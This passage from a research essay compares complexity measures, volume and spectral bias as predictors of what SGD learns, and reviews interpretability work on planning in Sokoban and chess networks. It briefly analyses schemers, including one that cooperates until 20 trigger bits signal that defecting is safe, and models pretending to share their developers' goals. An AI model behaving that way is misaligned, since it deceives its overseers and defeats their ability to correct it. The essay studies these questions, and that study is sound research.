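That makes a large difference for C. If each extra move reduces the reward by 2%, the new wall on the edge route lowers the value of the agent's position by only 4%, but it reverses the best move. The value function can therefore be smooth where the policy is not. But neighbouring cells differ in value by only a few percent, so small errors in the fast waves can make the agent choose the wrong move.

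Walls also create sharp jumps in value. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be 20 moves apart, and then one is worth a third less than the other. A network that learns slow waves first would blur this jump and overvalue the cell that is worth less. The agent might then walk up to the wall and get stuck, as B does. Methods that compute their training targets from the network's own predictions could also spread this error to other states.

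This argument applies results from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, where they may not fully hold. The agents that Elliott and colleagues trained on the open grid went through their phases in order of increasing sensitivity. But the moves rewarded most often also came first, so this order is weak evidence for a spectral bias too.

### What instruction bits add

Suppose m instruction bits select one of 2^m behaviours, and any two of these behaviours make different moves in half of all states. Flipping one instruction bit swaps one behaviour for another, so it changes the move half the time. The instruction therefore adds m/2 to the policy's average sensitivity. With 1,024 objects, E needs 10 instruction bits, which add 5. (If E uses B's comparison and the objects are scattered at random, the moves towards two of them differ only about 41% of the time, so the bits add about 4.)

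The average sensitivity that instruction bits add doesn't grow with the rest of the input. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, note that a function that depends on only k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k. Ten instruction bits can therefore add at most ten, however they interact.

Degree can rise by the full m, because recognizing one instruction out of 1,024 takes a product that includes all ten instruction bits. Degree and average sensitivity can also rank policies differently. For example, a stripped-down instruction-follower that takes a 10-bit instruction and 1,024 other bits, and outputs whichever of the other bits the instruction specifies, has an average sensitivity of 6 and a degree of 11. The parity of eight bits scores 8 on both, so the instruction-follower is simpler than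 parity by average sensitivity but more complex by degree. Average sensitivity seems the better guide here, since products of 11 bits carry only 1/1,024 of the instruction-follower's total squared weight.

The measures differ even more for schemers. A schemer might behave exactly like E unless 20 particular bits all indicate that it is safe to stop cooperating. This exception can add 20 to the degree, but it adds less than 0.001 to the average sensitivity because all 20 bits take those values in only about one in a million random inputs. A bias towards low average sensitivity would barely discourage such rare exceptions, though it wouldn't favour them either.

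### Do transformers learn short instructions?

The evidence on transformers is fairly encouraging for instruction-followers, because it suggests that they are good at learning functions that depend on a few bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. They trained both on 20 datasets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, with 100 runs for each design. Both learned more sensitive functions as training went on, but the transformers' final functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs' and fitted the data equally well. When the right answer depended on only a few bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, the transformers generalized almost perfectly while the LSTMs overfitted.

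Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs to a random function. The transformers filled in the remaining outputs in a way that made the learned function less sensitive than the true one, and the difference was largest with 128 training inputs.

Very long inputs may be harder. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied functions for which every input has at least one bit whose flip changes the output. They proved that almost every weight setting of a given transformer fails to compute such a function once inputs are long enough. Copying the first bit is one example, even though its average sensitivity is only 1, and a policy that obeys a one-bit instruction at the start of a prompt, whatever comes after it, is another. But the theorem doesn't say at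 what length the failures begin, and in their experiments transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths.

Noise in the training data is a more practical concern. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped some of the input bits in training, then tested the models on clean inputs. Transformers could still learn parity and majority over a few bits. They usually failed on random functions of a few bits, even though their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. The function that best predicts the output from noisy bits is often less sensitive than the true one, and the transformers learned that function instead. LSTMs also failed, so a bias towards low sensitivity can't fully explain the result. By analogy, training on garbled or ambiguous instructions could produce a policy that responds less to the details of an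 instruction than its developers intended.

### A bias that designers can change

Much of the preference for low frequencies comes from the architecture, particularly the activation function, the curve each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. ReLU, historically the most common choice, outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al.) measured the functions computed by many network designs with random weights. ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions at any depth and with any size of weights. With tanh (an S-shaped curve), Gaussian or sine activations, frequency rose sharply as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections lowered frequency, multiplying units together raised it, and adding more units per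 layer made no difference.

These differences persisted through training. One task was to add up a list of whole numbers, take the remainder after dividing by 10, 7 or 4, and say whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. Smaller divisors make the answer alternate faster. ReLU networks generalized only with a divisor of 10, though they could fit the training data for the others perfectly. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues scaled the activations' inputs to suit the task.

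*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) makes a seemingly opposite claim, that smooth activations such as tanh strengthen the spectral bias and ReLU's kink weakens it. The size of the weights may explain the difference. A tanh unit is smooth when its weights are small but becomes close to a step function when they are large. De Palma and colleagues also note that for some weight scales, a tanh network's sensitivity to small input changes can grow exponentially with depth.

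*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searched for the best activation function for each task and found little to gain over ReLU in image classification. But on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer, learned activations closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single shared activation averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

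The same study changed which of two equally rewarded clues a network relied on. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to give the right answer. ReLU networks used only the digit. Networks with a different activation function relied more on the photograph, but with enough training they too relied mainly on the digit. The choice between clues is similar to the choice between A and B when the target is always in the corner, so the result suggests that developers could influence such choices through the architecture, at least for a while.

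The effects are subtler in large pretrained models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They split images into coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) detail and measured how strongly the output responded to each. Smoothing the activations of one model raised the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42, while an earlier measure that doesn't separate frequencies stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In a vision transformer, reducing the scale of layer normalization raised the ratio from 2.64 to 3.31. But the ratio describes which details of an image matter, not how abruptly the output changes. A model that responded in proportion to the amount of fine texture would look complex by this measure, even though its output would change smoothly.

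Activation functions aren't the only cause of spectral bias, since *FreIE* (2025) reports it in time-series models that are entirely linear. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes networks that learn a curve for every connection, which makes them learn fast and slow waves more evenly but train less stably. The data matter too, since *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that the bias returns in these networks when successive inputs are correlated. Removing the bias altogether doesn't seem useful. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies, and it was practically useless because nothing in it favored one way of generalizing over another.

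Language models can also get around the bias through their first layer, a learned table that assigns a list of numbers to each token. Training can place two similar-looking tokens far apart in this table, so the later layers can respond smoothly to the numbers and still treat the tokens completely differently. Teney and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why transformers are so flexible. For E, "go to object 7" and "go to object 8" needn't be close together by the time the network chooses a move, so counting flipped instruction bits may overstate how hard it is to learn to follow instructions.

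## Which measure best predicts what SGD finds?

Program length and circuit size compare algorithms of different sizes, but developers fix a network's structure, size and running time before training, and SGD then only adjusts the weights. Belrose raised this objection in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He concluded that priors over Turing machines or over circuits of varying size don't apply to neural networks, and that people should take research on real networks more seriously.

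Hubinger replied that it is trivially easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose didn't see how and asked for an example. A simple one is to run every 1,000-bit string on a machine that stops reading once it has a complete program. A particular 100-bit program begins 2^900 of these strings, a share of 2^(−100), while a particular 300-bit program has a share of 2^(−300). Each extra bit of program halves the share, even though every string has the same length. A network with many spare weights behaves similarly, because an algorithm that relies on few weights leaves the others free to vary.

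So fixed size isn't much of a problem for Hubinger, but fixed structure and running time are, because a plain network can't run arbitrary loops. Belrose's objection doesn't apply to parameter-space volume, which counts weight settings instead of programs. (Hubinger also expected experiments to settle the matter sooner than theory.)

### Three things to predict

Someone might use a measure to predict any of the following:

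- the endpoint, meaning which function training ends on (A or B, for example)
- the order in which training passes through different functions, such as heading for the corner first and for the target later
- the accuracy of the final function on new examples.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Suppose a measure correctly predicts that a network will get 2 of 100 test images wrong. Those two could be any of 4,950 pairs, so 4,950 functions remain possible. In most experiments, the new examples also come from the same source as the training examples. If the target is always in the corner, A gets a perfect score on new placements too. Machine-learning researchers have studied accuracy most, but it is the least useful of the three for working out what a trained AI will pursue.

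### Does SGD follow volume?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether volume predicts which function SGD finds. For each function, they compared the probability that SGD ends on it after starting from random weights with the probability that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network gets every training example right. If the two probabilities agree, SGD does little more than pick a random network that fits the training data.

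Their main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits labelled odd or even, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.9 million weights. They identified each function by its answers on 100 other digits, so 2^100 (about 10^30) functions fit the training data. They trained a million networks, stopping each as soon as it made no training errors. Drawing random weights until a network fit all 10,000 labels was infeasible, so for the second probability they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that describes random networks exactly if their layers are infinitely wide.

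The two methods agreed very closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both. Each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, on a scale where the average function has a probability of 10^(−30). Functions found in both samples made up 97.7% of SGD's results. The SGD-trained networks got 1.88% of the test digits wrong on average, and the random ones 1.61%.

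The neural tangent kernel, the tool behind most proofs of spectral bias, describes SGD in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. On the same task, the functions it produced made up only 65.8% of SGD's results, so volume was the better predictor of what SGD found, at least in this experiment.

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on 45,000 film reviews, and a small network on 301 measurements of the ionosphere. They also tried four common variants of SGD. The correlation was always fairly strong, though weaker where they approximated the random networks more crudely. It held when they trained one variant for 64 more passes through the training data after it had stopped making errors, and it strengthened as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits.

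The agreement between SGD and random sampling broke down when 20% of the training labels were randomized. SGD's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random networks. SGD still found nearly all the functions with large volumes, but about three-quarters of its runs ended on functions that never appeared among the random samples.

Their explanation uses the idea of a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which SGD ends up at a given function. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, it probably has a much larger basin too. If the volumes are similar, the shape of the basins and the details of training can decide the result. Noisy labels make the volumes more similar. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, volume may be a poor guide to whether SGD finds a schemer or an instruction-follower. On Carlsmith's figures the two may differ by only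 a handful of bits, and volume predicts least reliably when differences are small.

Training settings also matter. When Mingard and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the volumes of the functions hadn't changed. Quadrupling the learning rate brought the error back down to 2.14%. They call such effects second-order, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but changing a routine setting still more than doubled the error.

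### Changing the bias on purpose

Volume and SGD's results might agree because a third factor influences both. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the volumes and checking whether SGD's results changed too.

They used ten-layer networks with tanh activations and seven input bits. In networks like these, drawing the initial weights from a wider bell curve weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. They estimated program length with a Lempel-Ziv measure, as in the original sampling experiments.

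When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, training usually ended on functions simpler than the correct one. With a standard deviation of 8, it usually ended on more complex functions, and the networks did much worse on simple tasks.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the second kind of network, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. In the first kind of network, each extra bit also roughly halved a function's probability, which cancelled the doubling and made all levels of complexity about equally likely before training.

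A small departure from exact halving greatly changes the total probability of longer functions. Suppose each extra bit divides a function's probability by 2^0.8 (about 1.74) instead of 2. A function that is 50 bits longer is 2^40 times less probable, but there are 2^50 times as many functions of that length, so together they are 1,024 times as probable as the shorter ones. Counting arguments for schemers depend on the same balance between the number of goals and the penalty on each. Nobody has measured that penalty for goals in a large language model.

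Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, explain how they turned this into a prediction. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of about

(1 − ε)^m

For example, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits 64 examples only about 0.1% of the time. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, then multiplied the average by the level's probability before training. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions SGD found, for three tasks and several sizes of training set.

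This is probably the best evidence that anything like program length predicts SGD's endpoint, but it is weaker than it looks. The formula predicts how complex the final function will be, but not which function it will be, and it requires knowing the correct function in advance. Mingard and colleagues note that other complexity measures give similar results, so the result doesn't favor program length over them. Widening the distribution of initial weights also changes where SGD starts, which can affect training in ways unrelated to volume.

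Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks too large for the formula, which were trained on images of digits and everyday objects. Wider initial weights again led to more errors. They add that SGD may have useful biases of its own, and that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

### Guess and check

A blunter test is to train networks without SGD. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, using "guess-and-check", which draws random weights until the network fits the training data, and other gradient-free methods. The resulting networks generalized about as well as SGD's. They argued that good generalization therefore comes from the large volume of good solutions and doesn't require any special bias in SGD, a claim now known as the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability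 in a neural network* (2022) came to a similar view from a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Weight settings that badly overfitted existed, but they took up too little of the weight space to be a likely result.

Guess-and-check works only with tiny training sets. Random guessing gets all 16 binary labels right once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion.

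Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from far larger weights than usual, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Large weights make a network's outputs extreme, so its loss is close to zero as soon as it classifies every training example correctly. SGD then has almost nothing left to improve, and training stops early at a solution that only just separates the classes.

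Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the original starting weights, SGD classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check was unaffected, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number doesn't change its classifications. So SGD's accuracy depended heavily on the scale of its starting weights, even though each function's volume stayed the same.

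They then varied the network's size to separate the effects of SGD from those of the architecture. Making the network wider improved SGD's results but hardly changed those of random networks, so they attribute the benefit to SGD. Making it deeper hurt both about equally, so they attribute the harm to the architecture.

Theoretical work reached a different conclusion about depth. In 2025, Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of networks, guess-and-check generalizes worse as width increases. They believe this is the first proof that the method can be inferior to gradient descent. But they also proved that it generalizes better as depth increases, and their experiments confirmed both effects. They concluded that there may be no simple answer to whether neural networks need gradient descent, even in simple settings.

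### A reply from 2026

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of training data explains much of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger datasets and a technique from molecular simulation. They found that in many models, most of the volume with low training loss generalized at least as well as carefully tuned SGD, though in one example this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

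Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between with the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm moves through weight settings at random, but penalizes levels of accuracy it has already visited, so it becomes less likely to return to them. The penalties that make it visit every level equally often show how many weight settings each level contains. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, and classified digits or clothing into ten categories. Even so, one run took 645 hours.

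Here are the accuracies on new images, averaged over three architectures and both datasets. Full-batch gradient descent uses every training example in each update, while SGD uses only some.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 75.5% | 78.8% |
| 600 | 71.0% | 79.5% | 81.7% |

SGD's lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to about 8.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias is essential when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

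The trend is less convincing if we count errors instead. Random networks made 1.50 times as many errors as SGD-trained networks with 30 images, 1.42 times as many with 300, and 1.41 times as many with 600. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead in percentage points also grew in three of the six combinations of architecture and dataset. So both methods improved with more data, but the experiment doesn't show that they would ever become equally good.

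The comparison at 10,000 digits suggests that they can, since random networks made slightly fewer errors than SGD's. But it relied on Gaussian processes, which model infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein object that the result doesn't carry over to practical networks, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that Gaussian processes leave out feature learning, in which a network develops its own internal descriptions of the input. That seems a serious omission for language models, whose usefulness depends heavily on what they have learned to represent.

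Guess-and-check experiments also compare accuracy, so they provide little evidence about which solution training reaches. Two methods can both get 80% of images right and make completely different mistakes. Pakman and colleagues argue that the hypothesis that "good solutions take up a lot of volume" can't be a basic fact about a network, because whether a solution generalizes well depends on the correct answers for data outside the training set. They treat the large volume as a consequence of simplicity bias on tasks that happen to have simple answers.

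### What training learns first

Most evidence about the order of learning comes from older work on supervised tasks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) summarizes some of this work. Kalimeris and colleagues found that early in training, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a cut-off, could account for most of what a much more flexible network had learned. The network learned more complex functions later.

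Shah and colleagues used SGD to train networks on data in which two inputs separated the classes equally well. The first needed only a single cut-off, while the second required dividing its range into three bands. The networks relied on the first, even when the second separated the classes by a wider margin. Hermann and colleagues found a similar preference for features that are easy to extract, even over features that predict the answer better but are harder to extract.

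These results fit every measure equally well, because a rule with one cut-off has a shorter program than a rule with two, needs fewer gates and weights, and changes its output less often. To learn which measure best predicts what SGD finds, we need cases where the measures disagree, and parity is the clearest. It has a short program and a small circuit, but ordinary networks struggle to learn it. This is strong evidence against program length and circuit size as general predictors, at least for networks that don't write out intermediate steps.

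Of the measures compared here, the spectral ones have the best record of predicting the order in which networks learn, since networks learn low-frequency patterns before high-frequency ones. The LLC also rose from phase to phase in Elliott and colleagues' grid agents, but how often each move earned reward could also explain the order of those phases.

The order of learning can affect the endpoint if no errors remain to correct. When the target is always in the corner, an agent that learns A first earns full reward, and no further update pushes it towards B. But if half the remaining placements contradict A, learning A first may only delay B. Evidence about order is therefore most useful for predicting the endpoint when reward doesn't distinguish the candidates.

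### Predicting accuracy

Researchers have proposed dozens of properties of a trained network that might predict its accuracy on new data, including the size of its weights, its margins and the flatness of the loss around it. Jiang and colleagues ran a very large comparison of such measures in 2019. According to Mingard and colleagues, measures of how well a network tolerates changes to its weights or inputs looked the most promising, but none explained why networks generalize at all.

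Flatness was the most popular of these ideas. A solution is flat if we can move the weights a little without raising the loss. Many studies found that flatter solutions generalize better. *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) reported that local entropy, which measures the volume of low-loss weights near a solution, predicted accuracy well in both shallow and deep networks.

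Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out a flaw in the simpler versions. If we multiply one layer's weights by ten in a ReLU network and divide the next layer's by ten, the network computes the same function, but the loss becomes much steeper in some directions and flatter in others. A measure that changes under this rescaling isn't a property of the function. The weight norm has the same flaw. The LLC stays the same, because stretching a region multiplies its volume by a constant and doesn't change the rate at which that volume shrinks.

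A more useful replacement looks at all the weight settings that fit the training data instead of the neighbourhood of one solution. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights get every example in a training set S right. A theorem from learning theory, which Mingard and colleagues use in their preprint, says roughly that for m training examples

typical error ≤ ln(1/P(S)) / m

Intuitively, a network that keeps making mistakes is very unlikely to pass m tests in a row, so if passing is fairly common, most networks that pass must be accurate. Suppose B takes up 2^(−100) of all weight settings. Then P(S) is at least 2^(−100) and ln(1/P(S)) is at most 69.3, so 1,400 placements guarantee a typical error below 5%. If the correct policy were a patternless table with a share of 2^(−12,100), and other policies added little to P(S), the same guarantee would take about 168,000 placements. The open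 grid has only 14,520, so an agent would have to see nearly all of them.

The theorem is about random networks, but Valle Pérez and colleagues found that it gave fairly tight predictions for SGD-trained networks on three standard image datasets, and correctly predicted that errors would increase as they randomized more labels. This is a success for volume, but a narrow one, because the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

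### How much depends on the route?

All the measures score finished solutions, so they can predict what SGD finds only to the extent that path dependence is low, meaning that the result doesn't depend much on the route SGD takes. Hubinger assumes low path dependence when comparing schemers with other models by complexity. In the same talk, Hubinger also considers high path dependence, in which case a lot depends on whether a model comes to share its developers' goal before it understands training well enough to pretend that it does.

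To test for path dependence, we need to know whether the proportion of runs that end on each function changes when we change the initialization, the order of the data or the step size. Variation between runs isn't enough to show it. If two functions have 60% and 40% of the volume that fits the data, and 1,000 training runs end on them 600 and 400 times, then the runs vary but volume has predicted the proportions exactly.

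In some experiments, the choice of optimizer and its settings made little difference to the result. Training from a million random starts led mostly to the same few tens of functions that volume predicted, and switching optimizers changed the results only modestly. Lai and Jin cite work by Geiping and colleagues, who removed the randomness from SGD by using all the training images in every update. With some explicit regularization, their network reached 95.67% accuracy on a standard image dataset, about the same as a well-tuned SGD baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning-rate schedule also made little difference to emergent misalignment.

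Other experiments suggest the opposite. Peleg and Hein raised accuracy almost 13 percentage points just by rescaling SGD's starting weights. In the 2026 experiment with binary weights, nearly all random networks that fit the data had about the same accuracy. But when Pakman and colleagues trained their basic network on 300 digits with SGD, the results had a standard deviation of 8 points, ten times as large as with full-batch gradient descent. Shaw and colleagues' transformers ended with a short solution to parity only when they started from one.

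The results that suggest low path dependence mostly come from training a network from random weights on plentiful, clean data. Path dependence looks higher when data are scarce, labels are noisy, or training starts from an unusual point. The later stages of language model training always start from such a point, because they begin with a pretrained model. In Harris and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a model's existing habits settled a tie in reward, which shows how much the starting point can matter. For post-training, the share of random weight settings that implement a policy is therefore probably the wrong quantity. The volume of such settings near the pretrained weights and the set of solutions that SGD can reach from there would be more relevant.

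Reinforcement learning adds another source of path dependence, because the agent's own behaviour determines which examples it learns from. An agent that has learned to head for the corner might give each other move a probability of 1%. Reaching a target five cells away in the wrong direction would then take five such moves in a row, which happens about once in 10 billion tries. The agent may therefore never receive the reward that would teach it B, even if B has a far greater volume than any other policy that earns full reward. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it is given the correct label for every training example, whatever it guesses. So even if volume perfectly predicted the endpoints of supervised training, we couldn't assume that it would also predict which policies reinforcement learning finds.

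### The tests so far

The table collects the main tests of each measure, including the experiments with grid agents, hand-built networks and waves.

| Measure | Prediction | Largest system in these tests | Tested on policies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length (Lempel-Ziv estimate) | Endpoint | Ten-layer networks with seven input bits | No | Predicted how complex SGD's functions would be, but parity is an exception |
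| Circuit size | None directly | Random networks with seven input bits | No | Correlated with volume |
| Weight description length (prequential) | Endpoint | Networks classifying digit images | No | Predicted when networks switch between clues, with a correlation of 0.976 |
| Weight description length (shortest weights) | Endpoint | Small transformers and recurrent networks | No | SGD missed the shortest solutions or drifted away from them |
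| Volume | Endpoint | Image networks with millions of weights, LSTM on 45,000 reviews | No | Usually within a factor of ten on clean digit labels, poor with 20% random labels |
| Volume | Accuracy | 152,000 binary weights, 600 training images | No | SGD was more accurate than random networks, by less as data increased |
| LLC | Order | Grid agents with about 200,000 weights | Yes | Rose at each transition, but didn't predict the timing |
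| Spectral measures | Order | Six-layer networks learning waves | No | Networks learned low frequencies first |
| Spectral measures (sensitivity) | Endpoint | Small transformers on strings of bits | No | Learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones |
| Flatness | Accuracy | Deep image classifiers | No | Often correlated with accuracy, but rescaling the weights can change it |

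## Do trained networks contain planners or heuristics?

The grid agents were the only policies in those tests, and Elliott and colleagues didn't look for a planner inside them. Researchers have looked inside other trained networks, and the measures give different predictions of what they should have found. Program length favours one general routine when the task is varied enough. Circuit size favours local rules until the task needs so many that search takes fewer gates. Weight count does the same in a plain network, but favours search in a network that reuses its weights. Spectral measures favour rules that depend on a few nearby things. Volume makes no separate prediction yet, because nobody has measured it for a planner and a bundle of heuristics that earn the same reward.

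### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the interpretability work uses a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. This network's three layers run three times for every move, with the same weights each time, and it carries a memory from move to move. It has just 1.29 million weights, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Its training is model-free, meaning it isn't given a model of how moves change the board.

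In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a DRC. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. From the activations at one square, the probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than probes given only the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows over the whole board, they mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

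Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by building 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route and normally chose the short one. They then added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In similar levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

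The plans that the probes read off the agent's activations also got steadily more accurate when it had extra time to think, because it was made to stand still for five moves. During training, the agent began to solve extra levels after such a pause at about the same time as the plans appeared. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that a DRC sometimes delays irreversible moves while it refines its plan, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1.

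*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the network's algorithm. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from that square. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

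The network starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets. Small groups of weights then extend each segment, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, until it meets something. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a segment and erase it so another route can replace it. If a box still has two routes, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

This closely resembles C as breadth-first search, which also marks squares outwards one step at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ slightly from its reward. The reward penalises every step, but the path channels don't record route length. The network usually takes shorter routes because they connect first. I don't think this counts against calling it a planner, since breadth-first search finds short routes in the same way.

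The result fits program length, and it fits weight description length in networks that share weights. C needs only a few dozen weights if the network can reuse them on every square and in every round, as the DRC does. A lookup table is not a plausible alternative, because an 8 by 8 board has more than 10^16 possible wall layouts even with nine squares set aside for the agent, boxes and targets, and Bush and colleagues' agent trained on only 250 million moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also got their network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the extension weights by 1.4, which wouldn't work if the network relied on stored routes.

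Spectral measures do worse here because one distant wall can reverse the best move. But each pass depends mainly on neighbouring squares, so the network computes a highly sensitive function through steps that each have low sensitivity, much as a transformer can learn parity by writing down a running total.

### Why finding a planner doesn't show that simplicity selected it

A simplicity bias determines which policy training finds when several earn the same reward, but in Sokoban a planner and a bundle of heuristics probably earn different rewards. If the planner solves 95% of levels and the best bundle that fits in the network solves 70%, the difference in reward pushes SGD towards the planner, even if the planner takes twice as many bits. So finding a planner in a trained network is compatible with a bias towards planners, a bias against them, or no bias.

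The choice of system also matters. Researchers study Sokoban because it is hard to play without planning, and the DRC because it already behaved as if it planned. The DRC's design also suits search, since it repeatedly applies the same local weights to a grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary architecture and in a DRC that played a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

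Search also added no computation in this setting, because the DRC runs nine layers for each move whether or not the move requires them. Using those layers for search is a disadvantage only if another use of them would have worked better, as in Vendrov's fixed-budget argument.

A cleaner experiment would train the same network on the open grid, where B and C earn identical rewards. If the network still developed path channels and extended them square by square, reward couldn't explain why. If it only compared coordinates, we would know that the Sokoban planner depended on Sokoban's difficulty.

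### Look-ahead in chess, and what overrides it

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. The network can also pick a move by itself in a single pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it treats each square of the board as one position in its input sequence.

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network looks ahead within that single pass. They took puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one found hard, and replaced the stronger network's activations at one square with its activations from a slightly altered board. The network gave the correct move a much lower probability when they did this at the square where the player's *following* move would land. A probe also predicted that later move from the activations, with about 90% accuracy in a replication.

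*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal there was weak. In puzzles with two good continuations, disturbing the squares for one often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it considers both.

However, the look-ahead doesn't seem to be one general routine. A single attention head (a component that moves information between squares) mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves elsewhere. Two other heads mattered when all three moves landed on the same square. When the opponent replied on a different square, no single head mattered much. The network seems to have several specialised ways of looking ahead, which would place it between C and D. This fits the rankings by circuit size and by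 weight count for plain networks, because a transformer with different weights in every layer has to store each step of search separately. Program length would favour one routine for all positions.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the network's output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. The paper collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Of these, 87.3% involved a sacrifice and 45.6% led to checkmate. On these puzzles, the network showed all the usual signs of look-ahead, though somewhat more weakly than on puzzles it solved.

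The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in one late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same kind of change raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network did worse on some of them.

The training objective didn't cause these failures. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Such positions are probably too rare in training to have taught the network an exception. Weight description length predicts this, since a crude rule that is almost always right needs few corrections. The failures also mean that finding a planner in a network doesn't show that the planner controls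 what the network does.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

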